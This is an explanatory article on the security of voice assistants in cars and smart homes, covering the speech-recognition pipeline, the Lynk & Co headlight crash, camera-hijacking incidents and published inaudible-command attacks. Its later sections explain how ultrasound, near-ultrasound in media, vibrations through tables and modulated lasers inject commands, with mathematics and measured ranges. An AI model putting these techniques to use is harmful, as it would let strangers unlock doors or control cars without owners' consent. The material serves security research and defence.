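# Security of Speech Recognition in Cars and Smart-Home Devices

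## How does a spoken command become an action?

A voice assistant picks up spoken requests, works out what the speaker wants and acts on it. Amazon's Alexa and Google's Gemini for Home are well-known examples in houses, and many carmakers now put an assistant in the dashboard. All of them rely on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text. Because these assistants can open locks, place orders and switch a car's lights on and off, their security has become a research field of its own. The concern is that a stranger, or a loudspeaker, may be able to give the commands. Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks and proposed checks against them, including SIEVE, a 2020 system for cars.

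Each attack or check works on a specific step between the sound and the action. The steps are easiest to see by following one command, "unlock the doors", spoken by a driver in a parked car.

### From air pressure to numbers

The driver's voice makes the air pressure in the cabin rise and fall rapidly. The number of these cycles per second is the sound's frequency, measured in hertz (Hz). People with good hearing can hear frequencies from about 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz (20 kHz), though the upper limit drops with age. Sound above that range is called ultrasound. Speech needs only part of the audible range. Most of what distinguishes vowels is below 4 kHz, while hissing consonants such as "s" reach 8 kHz and beyond.

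Engineers express the strength of a sound in decibels (dB), which compare its pressure *p* with a reference pressure *p*₀ of 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest sound a person can hear:

$$L = 20 \log_{10}(p/p_0)$$

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so each increase of 20 dB multiplies the sound pressure by ten. Ordinary conversation at one metre is about 60 dB, and in the open each doubling of the distance lowers the level by about 6 dB. For a machine, the absolute level matters less than the signal-to-noise ratio, the difference in decibels between the speech and the background noise. In the summer of 2026, a passenger on the Chinese island of Hainan filmed a driver repeatedly calling "close the sunroof" in a downpour, to no effect. In *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, 黄 (2026) reports an engineer's explanation that, with the roof open, rain, wind and road noise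 had drowned out the voice, and that damp microphones or a poor network connection may have made things worse.

A spoken command weakens on its way to the microphone, bounces off nearby surfaces and mixes with other sounds, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. The resulting signal has no labels to show which sounds came from the driver and which came from the radio.

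Inside the microphone, sound pressure moves a thin membrane, and this movement produces a small changing voltage. An amplifier makes that voltage larger. Ideally the output is proportional to the input, but real components deviate slightly, and this deviation makes ultrasonic commands possible. A low-pass filter then removes frequencies above a chosen limit. Finally, an analog-to-digital converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to a whole number.

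The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate. For speech, 16,000 is common, so if the driver takes one second to say "unlock the doors", the command becomes a list of 16,000 numbers. Such a list can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, here 8 kHz. At this rate, a 15 kHz tone gives exactly the same numbers as a 1 kHz tone, so the filter has to remove the higher frequencies before the signal reaches the converter.

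### The wake word

The microphone and converter run all the time, but the assistant processes a command only after its wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". A small program on the device scores how closely the last second or two of sound matches the phrase, and starts the rest of the processing when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold means the owner has to repeat the phrase less often, but the television sets the device off more often. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists wake-word sensitivity among the settings owners can change.

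The wake word keeps a device from responding to every conversation in the room. It has never provided much security, because anybody can say it, and makers are now relaxing the requirement. Google's Continued Conversation feature lets its speakers keep accepting speech for a few seconds after each answer, and *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) announced it for all supported languages. 黄 reports that the share of Chinese cars that accept some commands without a wake word grew several times over between 2023 and 2025.

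### From numbers to words

The 16,000 numbers still contain a great deal that has no bearing on the words. Chen and colleagues describe how a recogniser strips them down. Software reduces the noise, cuts out the silent stretches and divides the rest into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one every 10. For each frame a Fourier transform, a standard calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, gives the strength of each frequency. A bank of filters then groups the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which approximates human pitch perception. One common version of the scale is

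$$m = 2595 \log_{10}(1 + f/700)$$

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. On this scale the stretch from 0 to 1 kHz takes up about 1,000 mels and the stretch from 7 to 8 kHz only about 138, so the low frequencies get most of the bands. The logarithm of the energy in each band is the feature that the recogniser works with. Older systems added one more transformation, which yields mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), because their statistical models coped badly with neighbouring bands that rise and fall together. Neural networks have no such trouble, and many recognisers now skip that step.

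With 40 bands and 100 frames, the second of speech has shrunk from 16,000 numbers to about 4,000. The calculation also discards the sound's phase, the exact timing of each wave, to which human ears are not very sensitive. As Chen and colleagues point out, this loss matters for security because many different sounds produce the same or nearly the same features. Some of these sounds are unintelligible to people.

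Next, an acoustic model estimates which speech sounds the features probably represent, and a language model (in the older, narrow sense of the term) estimates which word sequences are likely. In the classic design the recogniser looks for the word sequence *W* that best combines the two, given the features *X*:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The second factor, how likely the words are, can decide between phrases that sound alike. "Unlock the doors" and "and lock the doors" sound similar but have opposite meanings, and the features alone may barely distinguish them. The recogniser picks the first largely because people rarely start a sentence with the second. Many newer systems train one network to do both jobs, but they still consider both how well the words match the sound and how likely the words are.

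### From words to a function call

To act on the transcribed text, the car's software has to identify the intent (unlock), the object (doors) and any missing detail, such as whether to unlock all the doors or only the driver's. Older assistants did this by matching the text against a fixed list of commands and analysing its grammar. *Mercedes shifts from “voice commands” to “agentic copilots”* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz described its earlier assistant as good at about 20 predefined tasks and brittle outside them.

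A car can transcribe a command correctly and still take the wrong action. In February 2026, a driver of a Lynk & Co car in China asked the assistant to turn off all the reading lights. The car switched off its headlights and ran into a barrier. The fixes suggest that the fault lay more in interpreting the request than in transcribing it. According to 黄, the related brand Zeekr changed how its software handles vague phrases such as "turn off all lights". Lynk & Co now lets drivers switch off the headlights of a moving car only by hand.

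Large language models have taken over much of this step. They handle freely worded commands well, but on their own they produce only text. When Amazon introduced Alexa+, the rebuilt version of its assistant, in February 2025, it explained that it had to build a separate layer connecting the models to APIs, the interfaces through which one program operates another. That layer lets a model trigger one device function or several in a row. In a car, the model then outputs a structured request such as "door locks: unlock, all", which the vehicle's software passes to the lock motors.

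Before the request reaches the motors, the car can also check whether it is allowed to carry out a command that it has correctly interpreted. This check is called command authorisation. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate step with four inputs: the transcribed command, information about the speaker, the state of the vehicle and the functions available. In one of the paper's test cases, which is almost the same as the command followed here, a passenger says "Unlock all doors" in a parked car, and the reference answer is to ask for confirmation. At highway speed, the car may need to refuse.

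### Whose words?

The steps up to the transcript do not establish who spoke. That requires speaker verification, a separate task that checks whether a voice belongs to a particular enrolled person. Developers train a speech recogniser to produce the same text whether a child, a visitor or a man with a cold says "unlock the doors". A verifier must instead detect the differences between voices, whatever the words are. It typically turns a few sample phrases from the enrolled person into a list of numbers that characterises the voice, does the same with each new command, and accepts the speaker if the two lists are similar enough.

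Products tend to use speaker verification for only some functions. Google's Gemini for Home is available to everyone in the house by default, but the household's manager can restrict searches of the camera history to people whose voices match. Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems*, judged verification too weak a defence by itself because a recording of the right person can pass. Checking that a living person is speaking is a separate task, called liveness detection.

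### Where the processing happens

The wake-word detector runs on the device. In 2018, Gong and Poellabauer described the recognisers behind household devices as running in the cloud, meaning the maker's data centres. The division between device and cloud has since shifted. *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes Echo speakers whose chips do advanced speech and audio processing, while the language models and the rest of the service remain in the cloud. The new Echo Dot that Amazon (2026) presented in October uses its chip to filter background noise and detect conversation.

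Splitting the work between the device and the cloud both helps and hinders security. An attacker cannot inspect a model that runs in a data centre and can only observe its responses. But if the device sends only one cleaned-up stream of sound to the cloud, any check that compares the raw signals of several microphones has to run on the device.

A newer design, the audio-language model, removes some of these steps. It is a language model that takes sound as direct input, without separate transcription. Part of the network converts stretches of sound into the same kind of internal representation that it uses for text, and the model produces its answer or function call from that representation. Tone of voice and background sounds, which a transcript leaves out, can then influence the result, and so can sounds that an attacker adds. Makers do not always say which design they use. BMW Group's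 *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction* says that its new assistant uses a large language model but does not specify whether the model receives sound or text.

### How common voice assistants are

China has the clearest figures for cars. The research firm 佐思汽研 (ResearchInChina), which 黄 cites, counted 19.428 million cars with voice systems in 2025, about 84.7% of the market. The share was 91% among electric and other "new energy" passenger cars and 76% among petrol cars. These figures cover that year's cars, not every vehicle on the road.

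In the United States, 35% of adults said they had a smart speaker in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports that the market research firm Parks Associates found them in half of households with internet. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Parks counted households instead of individuals, left out those without internet and included speakers with screens. AWS says there are more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that smart speaker shipments will fall by 6% this year, partly because people are keeping their speakers longer.

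The software changes faster than the hardware. Alexa+ uses Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Google is replacing its older Assistant with Gemini, even on first-generation speakers, so a language model from 2026 can now process commands picked up by a microphone from the 2010s.

Much the same is going on in cars:

- GM (2026) is offering Gemini as an update to about 4 million vehicles in the United States from model year 2022 on. Owners have to opt in, so the number in use will be lower.
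- BMW builds its new assistant on Alexa+ and planned to start with the iX3 in Germany and the United States in the second half of 2026.
- Mercedes-Benz describes its MBUX assistant as generative AI with several cooperating agents; Buntz names Gemini as the model behind the upgrade.

Some of these systems control much more than music and navigation. Perez reports in *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car* that GM's own OnStar assistant, due in the coming months on the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq, will open the glove box and charging port on request. Amazon's new Echo Dot connects directly to compatible door locks.

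### Where an outsider's signal can enter

Gong and Poellabauer marked four points of attack on a simple diagram of a voice-controlled system, and Chen and colleagues later examined the recogniser module by module. The following map combines their accounts, using the command "unlock the doors" as an example.

| Link | How an outsider's signal can enter |
|---|---|
| Air in the room or cabin | A loudspeaker adds recorded or synthetic speech to the mixture |
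| Microphone and amplifier | Ultrasound, laser light or radio waves produce a voltage that resembles speech |
| Device's operating system | Malicious software plays a command through the device's own speaker or feeds it in as a file |
| Feature extraction | A noise that people cannot understand yields the features of a command |
| Acoustic model | Small calculated changes to music or speech make the model output other words |
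| Language and intent | A phrase that sounds or means nearly the same triggers the wrong function |

An attack on a later link usually has to get through the earlier ones too. Sound that fools an acoustic model as a computer file may fail in an over-the-air attack, where it travels through the room or car cabin to the microphone. Echoes, noise and the loudspeaker distort it on the way. Gong and Poellabauer considered this distortion a clear limitation of the methods known in 2018.

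Command authorisation comes after all these steps and depends on them. In their tests, Afroze and colleagues assume that the transcript is accurate and that earlier components have correctly reported the speaker's role, whether the speaker is authenticated and whether the sound might be a replay. If the command came from a loudspeaker but those components reported an authenticated driver in a parked car, unlocking the doors may well be the correct decision given those reports.

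## Why is voice control a security risk in cars and homes?

Cars and smart speakers often don't identify who is talking, so they can't restrict who gives commands. A touchscreen responds only to people close enough to touch it, and an app only to people who can log in, but a microphone picks up any sound loud enough to reach it. Many assistants, including Gemini for Home, treat every voice alike unless the owner changes the settings.

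A voice assistant can respond to people outside the house, as a homeowner named Marcus learned in 2016. He had put an iPad in his living room to control his lights and an August smart lock by voice. MacDailyNews (2016) retells how a neighbour shouted, "Hey Siri, unlock the front door," from outside, and the lock opened. The iPad could hear him through the closed door, according to PYMNTS's *Smart Home Turns Out Not So Smart*. A passcode on the iPad would have stopped him, but Marcus would have had to type it before each command, which defeats the purpose of voice control.

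A shout measures roughly 85 dB at one metre. At four metres it is 12 dB quieter, and a closed door or window takes off perhaps another 25 to 30 dB. That leaves 43 to 48 dB at the microphone, which is quieter than conversation but may be enough for a voice assistant to pick up the command in a silent living room. In a car on the motorway, cabin noise is often 65 to 70 dB and would drown out a shout from the next lane.

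### Who can reach the microphone

Security researchers start from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they know and can do, and what they want. *Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on voice-controlled systems, assumes an attacker who may know the target's brand and model and may own the same device to practise on. It also assumes that the device's operating system, hardware and encrypted connection are secure, which leaves the microphone as the main way in.

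Attackers differ in how much they know about the software. In a white-box attack, they fully know the target model, for instance because it is open source. In a black-box attack, they can only observe its outputs, which is usually the case with commercial products. According to Xu and colleagues, attackers may want to eavesdrop, access personal information, or take unauthorised control, for instance to unlock doors.

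This description fits a skilled stranger, but many of the people who can reach a microphone need no skill at all.

| Source of the sound | Route to the microphone | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger or visitor | Speaks in the cabin or room | Control of windows, lights, locks or purchases; a prank or harassment |
| Child | Copies what the adults say | Orders and entertainment, usually with no wish to do harm |
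| Caller | Comes through a phone or car loudspeaker | A command from far away, with the chance to hear the reply |
| Broadcaster | Comes through a radio or television | The same command in many homes or cars at once |
| Publisher of a song or video | Comes through whatever device plays the file | The same reach, at a moment the listener chooses |
| Intruder in another device | Speaks through a hacked camera or speaker | A command given while watching or listening to the room |
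| Person outside a house | Shouts or plays a recording at a door or window | Entry |
| Person in another car | Plays loud sound through an open window | Distraction or a dangerous command, most plausibly in slow traffic |

Several of these routes allow a replay attack, in which someone plays recorded or synthetic speech through a loudspeaker to command a device. The attacker does not need to be present, and the speech can be in the owner's voice.

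Attackers who can hear the assistant's reply have an advantage because they can respond to it. For example, a caller can answer when the assistant says "Which door?" A broadcaster has to use the same phrase in thousands of different rooms without hearing any replies, but needs it to work in only a small fraction of them. Passengers have the easiest access, but in most cars they could also cause a crash by grabbing the steering wheel, so voice control adds little to what they can already do. It adds far more for someone who could not otherwise reach the controls.

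### How a car differs from a home

The noise that makes speech hard to recognise in a moving car also hinders an attacker. A command from outside has to be loud enough to stand out from the noise, so the driver will probably hear it too, unless the attacker disguises it or uses a signal that people cannot hear.

The people in a car also sit in fixed places. The driver's mouth stays within a small area relative to the microphones, so the car can in principle use the direction of a voice to work out which seat it came from. SIEVE builds on this idea. Direction is much less useful to a smart speaker, because its owner may give a command from the sofa, the kitchen or right beside the television.

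The loudspeakers in a car's doors and dashboard play phone calls, radio and streamed music close to the microphones. Because the car produces this sound, it can subtract much of it from the microphone signal. Xu and colleagues list this technique, acoustic echo cancellation, among the normal steps in processing speech. Some of the sound always remains because reflections in the cabin alter it. The car also cannot cancel sound from a phone on the back seat, because it has no copy of that audio. Similarly, a smart speaker can cancel its own music but not the sound of a television, which reaches its microphones like any other voice in the room.

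An attacker's potential gains also differ between cars and homes. In a home, the most valuable commands are those that give access or spend money, such as opening a lock, switching off an alarm or placing an order. A smart speaker stays in the same spot for years and is nearly always on, so an attacker can wait until everyone has gone out. Other connected devices add to the risk, because anything with a loudspeaker and an internet connection could play commands to the assistant.

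In a moving car, someone is always close enough to notice a strange voice or an unexpected action, but they may have very little time to react. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres every second, so if its headlights go off for ten seconds on a dark road, it covers more than a quarter of a kilometre without them. At home, a front door may be open for the same ten seconds before any harm results.

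### The Lynk & Co crash

A Lynk & Co Z20 crashed in China on 25 February 2026 because of an error, not an attack. The crash is still one of the clearest examples of the harm a single wrong command can cause at speed.

The driver of a Z20, a compact electric SUV that went on sale in late 2024, was on a highway in the dark and asked the assistant to turn off the reading lights. The car switched off its headlights as well. The road had no street lighting, and the driver panicked, according to the news service Internet Info Agency (2026). 黄 gives the command as "turn off all reading lights", while Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) leaves out the "all".

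The driver tried to turn the headlights back on by voice. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that the assistant replied "operation could not be completed", but a report by Internet Info Agency says the system failed to respond to several attempts to wake it. The lights stayed off, and the car hit a barrier. No injuries were reported. A dashcam recorded the crash, and *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) notes that the occupants seem to be talking normally just afterwards.

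Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on the social network Weibo within a day, on 26 February. Mu acknowledged that a voice command had mistakenly turned off the headlights of a moving Z20, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026). The driver says the darkness then caused the crash, and the video makes that account plausible. Mu also announced the software update that leaves the headlights of a moving car under manual control only.

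After the update, some owners told Global Times that the quick response had reassured them, while others said such a basic safety flaw should never have occurred. According to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026), Lynk & Co did not formally recall the cars, although some experts wanted a recall for transparency. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that the incident was better seen as a stage in the development of smart cars than as a failure of product quality, and that voice recognition might need another five to ten years or longer to mature.

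Tests of other cars cast doubt on Zhang's explanation. Within two days, Internet Info Agency reported results for several brands. A Tesla told the driver to park first, and a Xiaomi accepted the command only in Park. XPeng cars allowed it only through shortcuts that owners had set up. Zeekr models and the Deepal S05, however, turned off their headlights while driving when someone said "turn off all lights". Tesla and Xiaomi prevented this with a simple check that the car was parked, not with more mature recognition technology.

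Ismail reports that in the owners' tests, most of the cars blocked a specific request to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted vague requests about "any" or "all" lights. Developers had probably attached a safety check to the headlight command and forgotten that a command for a group of lights also included the headlights. 黄 reports that, besides correcting its handling of such phrases, Zeekr began reviewing all functions related to driving safety across its range.

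Until the makers closed this gap, an attacker might have turned off the car's headlights by saying four ordinary words in a phone call played over its loudspeakers or in a podcast, provided that the car did not check who was speaking. The attacker would not have needed to know anything about the recogniser, because it would have transcribed the words correctly.

The driver tried to restore the lights through the same voice system that had just made the mistake, and those attempts failed. A switch within easy reach would have let the driver turn the lights back on without the assistant. China's industry ministry had proposed mandatory physical controls for essential functions less than two weeks before the incident.

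### Malicious use outside laboratories

There are very few documented cases of intruders giving commands to a voice assistant. The clearest comes from Fort Worth, Texas, in the late 2010s. Audrey and Hunter Coleman were in bed when they heard a stranger's voice in their apartment say, "Alexa, play 'Despacito'." According to WFAA's *Hacker takes over Fort Worth couple's Nest camera*, music began to play on their smart devices. The voice was coming from their Nest security camera, and when Hunter went to look, the stranger swore at him and told him to stop looking at the camera.

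The intruder had used one company's camera to give orders to another company's assistant. Logging in to the camera took no special skill. Nest told reporters that such cases involved passwords that customers had also used on other websites that had been breached, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The song was harmless, but the intruder could also have tried asking the assistant to unlock a door.

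A couple in Milwaukee had a similar experience, though it is less clear how the intruder operated their devices. Fox Business' *Couple says smart home system was hacked* describes a voice from their camera, vulgar music and a thermostat that climbed above 90°F (32°C). The thermostat was also a Nest, so someone who had broken into the account could have turned it up without using voice commands.

Far more often, intruders have used hijacked loudspeakers to frighten people. In January 2019 a California family heard their Nest camera announce that North Korean missiles were heading for the United States, according to Security Today's *Hackers Hijack Nest Security Camera, Issue False Missile Attack Warning* (2019). Later that year the technology site Motherboard found a group that harassed owners of Ring and Nest cameras live on a podcast. Software that tries leaked passwords in bulk was popular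 at the time on the forum that advertised the show. In December 2020 the FBI's warning *Recent Swatting Attacks Targeting Residents With Camera and Voice-Capable Smart Devices* described offenders who made hoax emergency calls to send armed police to a house, then watched through the victim's camera and spoke to the officers through its loudspeaker.

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) against the camera maker Ring, an Amazon subsidiary, alleges that attackers compromised the accounts of about 55,000 American customers between January 2019 and March 2020, and that in at least 910 of those accounts they went further, for example by watching live or stored video. Some attackers set off alarms, changed device settings or used the cameras to threaten people. None of the eight examples of abuse listed in the complaint is a command to a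 voice assistant.

All these intruders came from outside, but people who know the owner have easier access. In *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices*, Moh, Datta and colleagues asked Americans about friends, relatives and partners. In their representative survey of 483 people, 43% had experienced unauthorised use of a smart device, and at least 19% had experienced misuse, meaning unauthorised use that caused harm. These figures cover all smart devices, however they were operated, so they do not show how often anyone misused a voice command.

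Some of this misuse is part of domestic abuse. In *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) ran 25,000 Google searches to find accounts of abuse through smart devices, and examined 320 of the resulting pages and forum posts by hand. They identified 32 types of device used for abuse, and found that some abusers harassed their victims with door locks, appliances and speakers. They were most worried about "intended use", where the device does what its maker designed it to do. Checking voices gives little protection against this, because an abusive partner may well be an enrolled user and may even have installed the system.

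How much comfort can owners take from the lack of recorded attacks by sound? Grooten (2018), in *We cannot ignore the increased use of IoT in domestic abuse cases*, accepted that security specialists tend to overstate how likely criminals are to exploit flaws in connected devices. Research on machine learning in general gives some support to that view:

- *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2023 review of supposedly real-world attacks on such systems, has a separate category for attacks that academics carried out without malice.
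- *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) notes that attacks in practice have not needed the complexity found in academic papers.
- In the neighbouring field of detecting network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real intruders using the calculated attacks that researchers study most.

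None of the camera break-ins required ultrasound or specially altered music. With a stolen password, an intruder could see into a bedroom, speak to the people there and change the settings, so there was little reason to spend months developing a hidden sound.

However, the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that attacks do not happen. Stephenson and colleagues point out that victims often do not report abuse through smart devices to the authorities, and that no formal archive of incidents exists. Successful voice attacks may also be hard to recognise. The Colemans knew about theirs because the intruder wanted them to hear it. If a thief opened the door of an empty house by playing a recording of the owner's voice, the assistant's history might show only a normal request. These cases also come from homes, so they tell us little about cars.

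Cases from 2019 are also weak evidence of what attackers will do now. Reused passwords were an easy way into accounts then, and fewer than 2% of Ring's customers adopted two-factor authentication that year, according to the FTC. In 2023, the FTC announced a settlement that required Ring to introduce multi-factor authentication for customer accounts. As logging in with a stolen password gets harder and assistants gain control of more locks and car functions, attacking through the microphone could become more worthwhile.

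## How can a command be sent without audible sound?

Ultrasound and laser light can both make a microphone produce a speech signal when nobody in the room hears speech. Ultrasound can carry a recorded command, which the microphone's circuits convert back into ordinary speech. A laser beam whose brightness varies with the recording can have the same effect without any sound. Researchers have used both methods to operate phones and smart speakers, whose owners would have heard at most the assistant's reply.

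### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

An inaudible voice command starts with a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier. The attacker makes the carrier stronger and weaker in step with the recorded speech, much as an AM radio station does with a radio wave. The mathematics is easiest to follow with a single tone in place of speech. The transmitted signal is then

$$s(t) = (1 + m\cos\omega t)\cos\Omega t$$

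where Ω is the frequency of the carrier and ω that of the tone, both multiplied by 2π as is usual in such formulas. The number *m*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the tone varies the carrier. Multiplying this out gives three ultrasonic tones, at Ω − ω, Ω and Ω + ω. There is no component at ω itself, so a person hears nothing.

A perfectly proportional microphone would pass on only these three tones, and the low-pass filter would remove them. The slight deviation in real components adds a little of the signal's square:

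$$\text{output} = a\,s + b\,s^2$$

Here *a* is the normal sensitivity and *b*, which is much smaller, describes the imperfection. Because cos² *x* = (1 + cos 2*x*)/2, the squared term equals

$$b\,s^2 = \frac{b}{2}(1 + m\cos\omega t)^2(1 + \cos 2\Omega t)$$

Everything multiplied by cos 2Ω*t* lies near twice the carrier frequency, far above hearing. The rest is

$$\frac{b}{2}\left(1 + \frac{m^2}{2}\right) + b\,m\cos\omega t + \frac{b\,m^2}{4}\cos 2\omega t$$

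The middle term is the original tone, restored. The last is an unwanted tone at twice its frequency, which has at most a quarter of its strength and is therefore at least 12 dB weaker. For a 1 kHz tone on a 30 kHz carrier, the microphone's output contains these frequencies:

| Frequency | Comes from | After a low-pass filter set at 8 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 29, 30 and 31 kHz | *a·s* | Gone |
| 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 kHz | *b·s²* | Gone |
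| 0 (a constant voltage) | *b·s²* | Remains, but carries no sound |
| 1 kHz | *b·s²* | Remains: the hidden tone |
| 2 kHz | *b·s²* | Remains, at least 12 dB weaker |

The signal already contains the 1 kHz tone when it reaches the filter, and the filter does not remove the tone because it looks like any other audible sound.

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) confirmed the effect on two common types of microphone and then tested it with speech. They measured how much the features of a synthetic "Hey" were distorted in two recordings, one of ordinary playback through a phone and one of an ultrasonic version. Recognisers can usually handle distortion scores below 8. The ordinary playback scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic version 7.6, so the hidden word was badly distorted but still usable.

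The squaring that recovers the speech also limits the attack. Halving the ultrasound's pressure reduces the recovered speech to a quarter of its amplitude. In open air, doubling the distance therefore weakens a hidden voice by 12 dB, compared with 6 dB for ordinary sound, and air absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs speech.

### From centimetres to metres

Zhang and colleagues tested DolphinAttack on 16 types of device and seven speech recognition systems. They counted a command as successful only if the device recognised every word. These are some of the greatest distances they reached, in an office with about 55 dB of background noise except for the car:

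| Device | Wake word | Command, with the assistant already listening |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | Failed |
| Audi Q3 | Not tested | 10 cm |

The Apple devices all used Siri, but their ranges differed greatly, which suggests that the microphones and circuits were the main cause. Background noise also made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch accepted an inaudible "turn on airplane mode" command every time in simulated office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise of 75 to 85 dB.

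Siri was supposed to respond only to its owner's "Hey Siri". Zhang and colleagues trained an iPhone 4s on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, and 35 of them activated it without any recording of the "owner". This weakness in the 2017 voice check was unrelated to ultrasound, but an attacker could exploit both together.

Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported similar work from the same summer, with success rates of 100% against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

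An attacker can't extend the range just by turning up the power, because loudspeakers distort sound in the same way as microphones. Strong ultrasound partly turns into audible speech at the loudspeaker, so people nearby hear the command. In another paper called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) avoided this by dividing the speech into narrow frequency bands and playing them through an array of 61 small ultrasonic speakers. The distortion from each band then falls mostly at very low frequencies, where human hearing is poor. They calculated the division to keep the total leakage below the threshold of hearing, and measured it at 5 to 10 dB below.

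With this array, an Amazon Echo responded to its wake word in half of the attempts at 24 feet (7.3 metres). The greatest distances were 27 feet for Siri and 30 feet for Samsung's assistant. Roy and colleagues considered an attacker who parks outside a house and silently gives orders to the smart speaker inside. The attack worked from outdoors through open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed. They did not settle whether it would work through closed doors and windows with more power.

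Zhang's group also increased the attack's range from 1.7 to 19.8 metres, according to the survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). The basic signal has stayed the same. The attack in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) still adds a plain carrier to a carrier modulated with speech.

### Using the victim's own loudspeaker

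All these attackers need an ultrasonic transmitter near the target. NUIT ("near-ultrasound inaudible trojan"), presented by Xia, Chen and Xu in 2023, removes that requirement by using the victim's speaker to attack the victim's microphone. *METAGUARDIAN* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) gives NUIT's centre frequency as 18 kHz and its success rate as over 80% at 3.8 metres.

Many ordinary loudspeakers can play sound at 18 kHz, and a standard audio file can store it, since 44,100 samples per second can hold frequencies up to about 22 kHz. The command could therefore arrive in a video or a song. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an attacker might hide commands in online videos, but they kept their own signals above 20 kHz because children can hear the band just below. A child or teenager might therefore notice a NUIT signal that an adult would miss. Streaming services tend to compress sound,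 which often removes the highest frequencies and could damage the command.

### Through a table

Ultrasound also travels through solids. A group including Qiben Yan of Michigan State University presented SurfingAttack in 2020. In this attack, a small device under a table sends ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. The attack worked on 17 phone models, according to Scientific American's *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects*.

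The researchers could also hold a conversation with the assistant. According to The Hacker News (2020), they first turned the phone's volume down so far that the owner would not notice the assistant's replies, then picked them up with a hidden microphone under the table. This gave them access to anything the assistant would read aloud, which Yan said could include private messages and authentication codes.

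Accounts of SurfingAttack's range disagree widely. The Hacker News gives 30 feet (about 9 metres), while Schneier (2020), in *Hacking Voice Assistants with Ultrasonic Waves*, gives 43 centimetres. Both could be right for different surfaces, but the shorter figure is closer to later measurements on furniture. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, repeated the attack on five materials, including wood, glass and steel. The distance at which half the commands still worked ranged from 45 to 110 centimetres.

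Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to dispersion. In a thin board, a wave's speed rises roughly with the square root of its frequency, so parts of a command sent together arrive at slightly different times, which distorts the speech. Their attack, SUAD, tries to correct for this distortion in advance. Microphones under the table pick up the sound of the phone being put down, and SUAD locates the phone from small differences in when the sound reaches each microphone. A neural network then generates the command in a copy of the owner's voice, made from about five seconds of recording, with a correction for the distance to the phone and the table's material.

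SUAD activated the assistant on six phones, from the Samsung Galaxy S6 to the Galaxy S24, with a median success rate above 89.8%, compared with at most 74% for SurfingAttack. Commands worked at least 82.8% of the time. The range grew to 113 to 158 centimetres, depending on the material. Objects on the table made little difference, although they blocked DolphinAttack's path through the air.

These rates come from favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues trained the network on the same table materials used in the tests, and an attacker would rarely have a sample of the victim's table. Thicker wood also lowered the success rate, which at the higher of two power levels fell from 84% through 10 millimetres to about 33% through 20 millimetres. Someone also has to fix the device under the table beforehand, so the attack suits a café or a shared office better than a stranger's home.

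### Commands sent by light

*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) used a laser instead of sound to send commands. The researchers varied the laser's brightness to match the waveform of a recorded command and aimed it at the small opening through which sound reaches the microphone. The microphone produced a matching voltage, which the device treated as speech.

To find out why microphones respond to light, researchers opened one of the kind used in phones and smart speakers and lit its parts separately. The signal was strongest when they lit the chip that turns the membrane's movement into a voltage, because light frees electric charge in the chip's transistors. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy eliminated that signal, but light on the membrane still produced one. The researchers suspect that the flickering beam makes the membrane vibrate. In a normal attack, the light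 probably reaches both parts.

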